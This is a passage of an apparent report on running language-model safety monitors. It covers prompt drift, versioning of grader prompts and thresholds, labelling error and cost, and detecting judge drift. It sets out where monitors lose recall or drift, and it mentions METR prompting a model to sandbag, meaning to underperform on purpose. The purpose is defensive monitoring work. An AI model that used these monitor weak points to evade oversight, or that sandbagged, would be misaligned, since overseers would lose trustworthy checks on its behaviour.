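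The model can also affect the verdicts. *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (2026) had two versions of Claude Opus review 24 papers under different prompts. When the prompt said that about 30% of submissions are accepted, Opus 4.6 accepted 92% of the papers and Opus 5.5 accepted 12%. With a one-line system prompt instead of the usual one, the gap shrank from 80 percentage points to 43 because Opus 4.6 accepted fewer papers. A test with only one of these prompts would give a misleading estimate of the difference between the models.

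Zhang and Yang found a similar interaction when they reworded the prompt for the two Mistral models. The standard deviation of the new model's scores rose from 0.31 to 0.53 points, so it distinguished more between proposals. The old model's standard deviation fell only slightly, from 0.94 to 0.87. Changing the temperature had much less effect.

The operator should also record how much the model reasons in each run, because the reasoning setting doesn't guarantee a fixed amount. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) reports that one model with a fixed version name reasoned on 59% of runs at the low setting in June and on none in August. A change like that between two halves of a factorial test would confound the results.

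### Prompt drift and prompt versions

People often tidy up a monitoring prompt without expecting any effect. Zhu (2026) tested edits of this kind in *Prompt-Level Drift as an Operational Monitoring Problem*, a workshop paper from the machine learning conference ICLR. The models had to write answers in three sections, and other models graded the answers out of 10. When the prompt implied the required format instead of stating it, the number of answers that broke the format rose from 8 to 34 out of 48, and the average grade fell from 7.69 to 2.75.

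Zhu then had ChatGPT grade the same eight of Gemini's answers under three versions of the grading prompt. The average grade was 0 with the first version, 8 with the second and 10 with the third. ChatGPT also marked all eight answers as breaking the format under the first version and none under the other two.

Eight answers are too few to show how common such shifts are. But a model decided which answers broke the format, and all eight appear to be among the 34 failures, so part of the rise in the main finding may come from the grading prompt. A monitor's developers can avoid this problem by using a program to check whether the score is between the right tags.

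An operator faces the same risk when a language model, the grader, produces the reference scores. If someone edits the grader's prompt between two tests, the monitor's measured error can change even though the monitor hasn't. Zhu recommends keeping the grader at one version and never pooling scores from different grading prompts. Zhu also recommends trying each prompt edit on a small share of traffic first and deciding in advance what would lead the operator to reverse it.

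Apple advises developers to compare outputs from the old and new models and to keep a separate version of the prompt for each model if it needs changes. It suggests storing each prompt in its own file, with a version number in the name and a log of changes. Loading prompts from a server makes it easier to go back to an earlier version.

A monitor's operator should store the model version, prompt, reasoning setting, output limit, threshold and the program that reads the score under one version number, and change them together. For example, the credentials monitor uses a threshold of 7 with the old model and 8 with the new one. Restoring the old model but keeping the threshold at 8 would lower recall from 78% to 59% on the fitting half.

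### What the test cases cost

Running the models usually costs much less than labelling the cases. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, had people review 2,690 transcripts for MALT, a dataset of agent transcripts. It left out of this review another 8,229 transcripts that looked harmless, and it estimates that about 6% of their labels are wrong.

A labelling error rate of 6% would be far too high for setting a threshold at 1% false positives. Among 1,000 transcripts labelled harmless, about 60 would be harmful, and the operator would raise the threshold until the monitor flagged no more than 10 of the 1,000. Shire and Kim deliberately introduced this kind of error by adding high-scoring harmful prompts to a set of 1,000 harmless ones. When these made up 1% of the set, the refitted monitor caught less than 2% of harmful prompts. Ordinary labelling errors would probably do less damage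 because not all the mislabelled transcripts would have high scores, but people should still review every transcript labelled harmless that scores near or above the threshold.

Collecting examples of a rare harm takes a lot of labelling. If one transcript in 1,000 contains a leak, an operator would have to label about 100,000 random transcripts to find 100 leaks. Labelling only the transcripts that the current monitor flags would take much less work, but it would leave out the leaks that the monitor misses and so overstate its recall.

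Researchers often create harmful cases to test on. METR found no natural examples of sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms, so it prompted a model to sandbag. It warns that cases created this way are often obvious. High recall on planted leaks may therefore be weak evidence that a monitor catches subtle ones. An operator can add real leaks found in use, even if there are only a few, and report recall on them separately.

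Test cases also go out of date as agents get new tools, and an operator who keeps adjusting the prompt to the same cases will eventually overfit it to them. Published cases could end up in the training data of later models, which is one reason METR released only 7,179 of its 10,919 transcripts. According to Berlin, harmful cases in security change quickly while harmless ones stay comparatively stable, so the harmful cases probably need replacing more often.

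Some test cases should stay the same so that they can reveal a change in the monitor. In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) had a judge regularly rescore a fixed set of human-labeled cases. Because the cases never change, a lasting shift in their scores must come from the judge. This method detected a switch from Gemini 3.1 Pro to Gemini 3.5 Flash in all 60 simulated runs.

Each significance test for a shift is another chance of a false alarm. When Li ran an ordinary test after every new score, 75% of runs where nothing had changed gave a false alarm. Li's method accounts for continuous checking. A simpler option is to rescore the fixed cases once a month and after every announced update, with a stricter significance level to account for the repeated tests.
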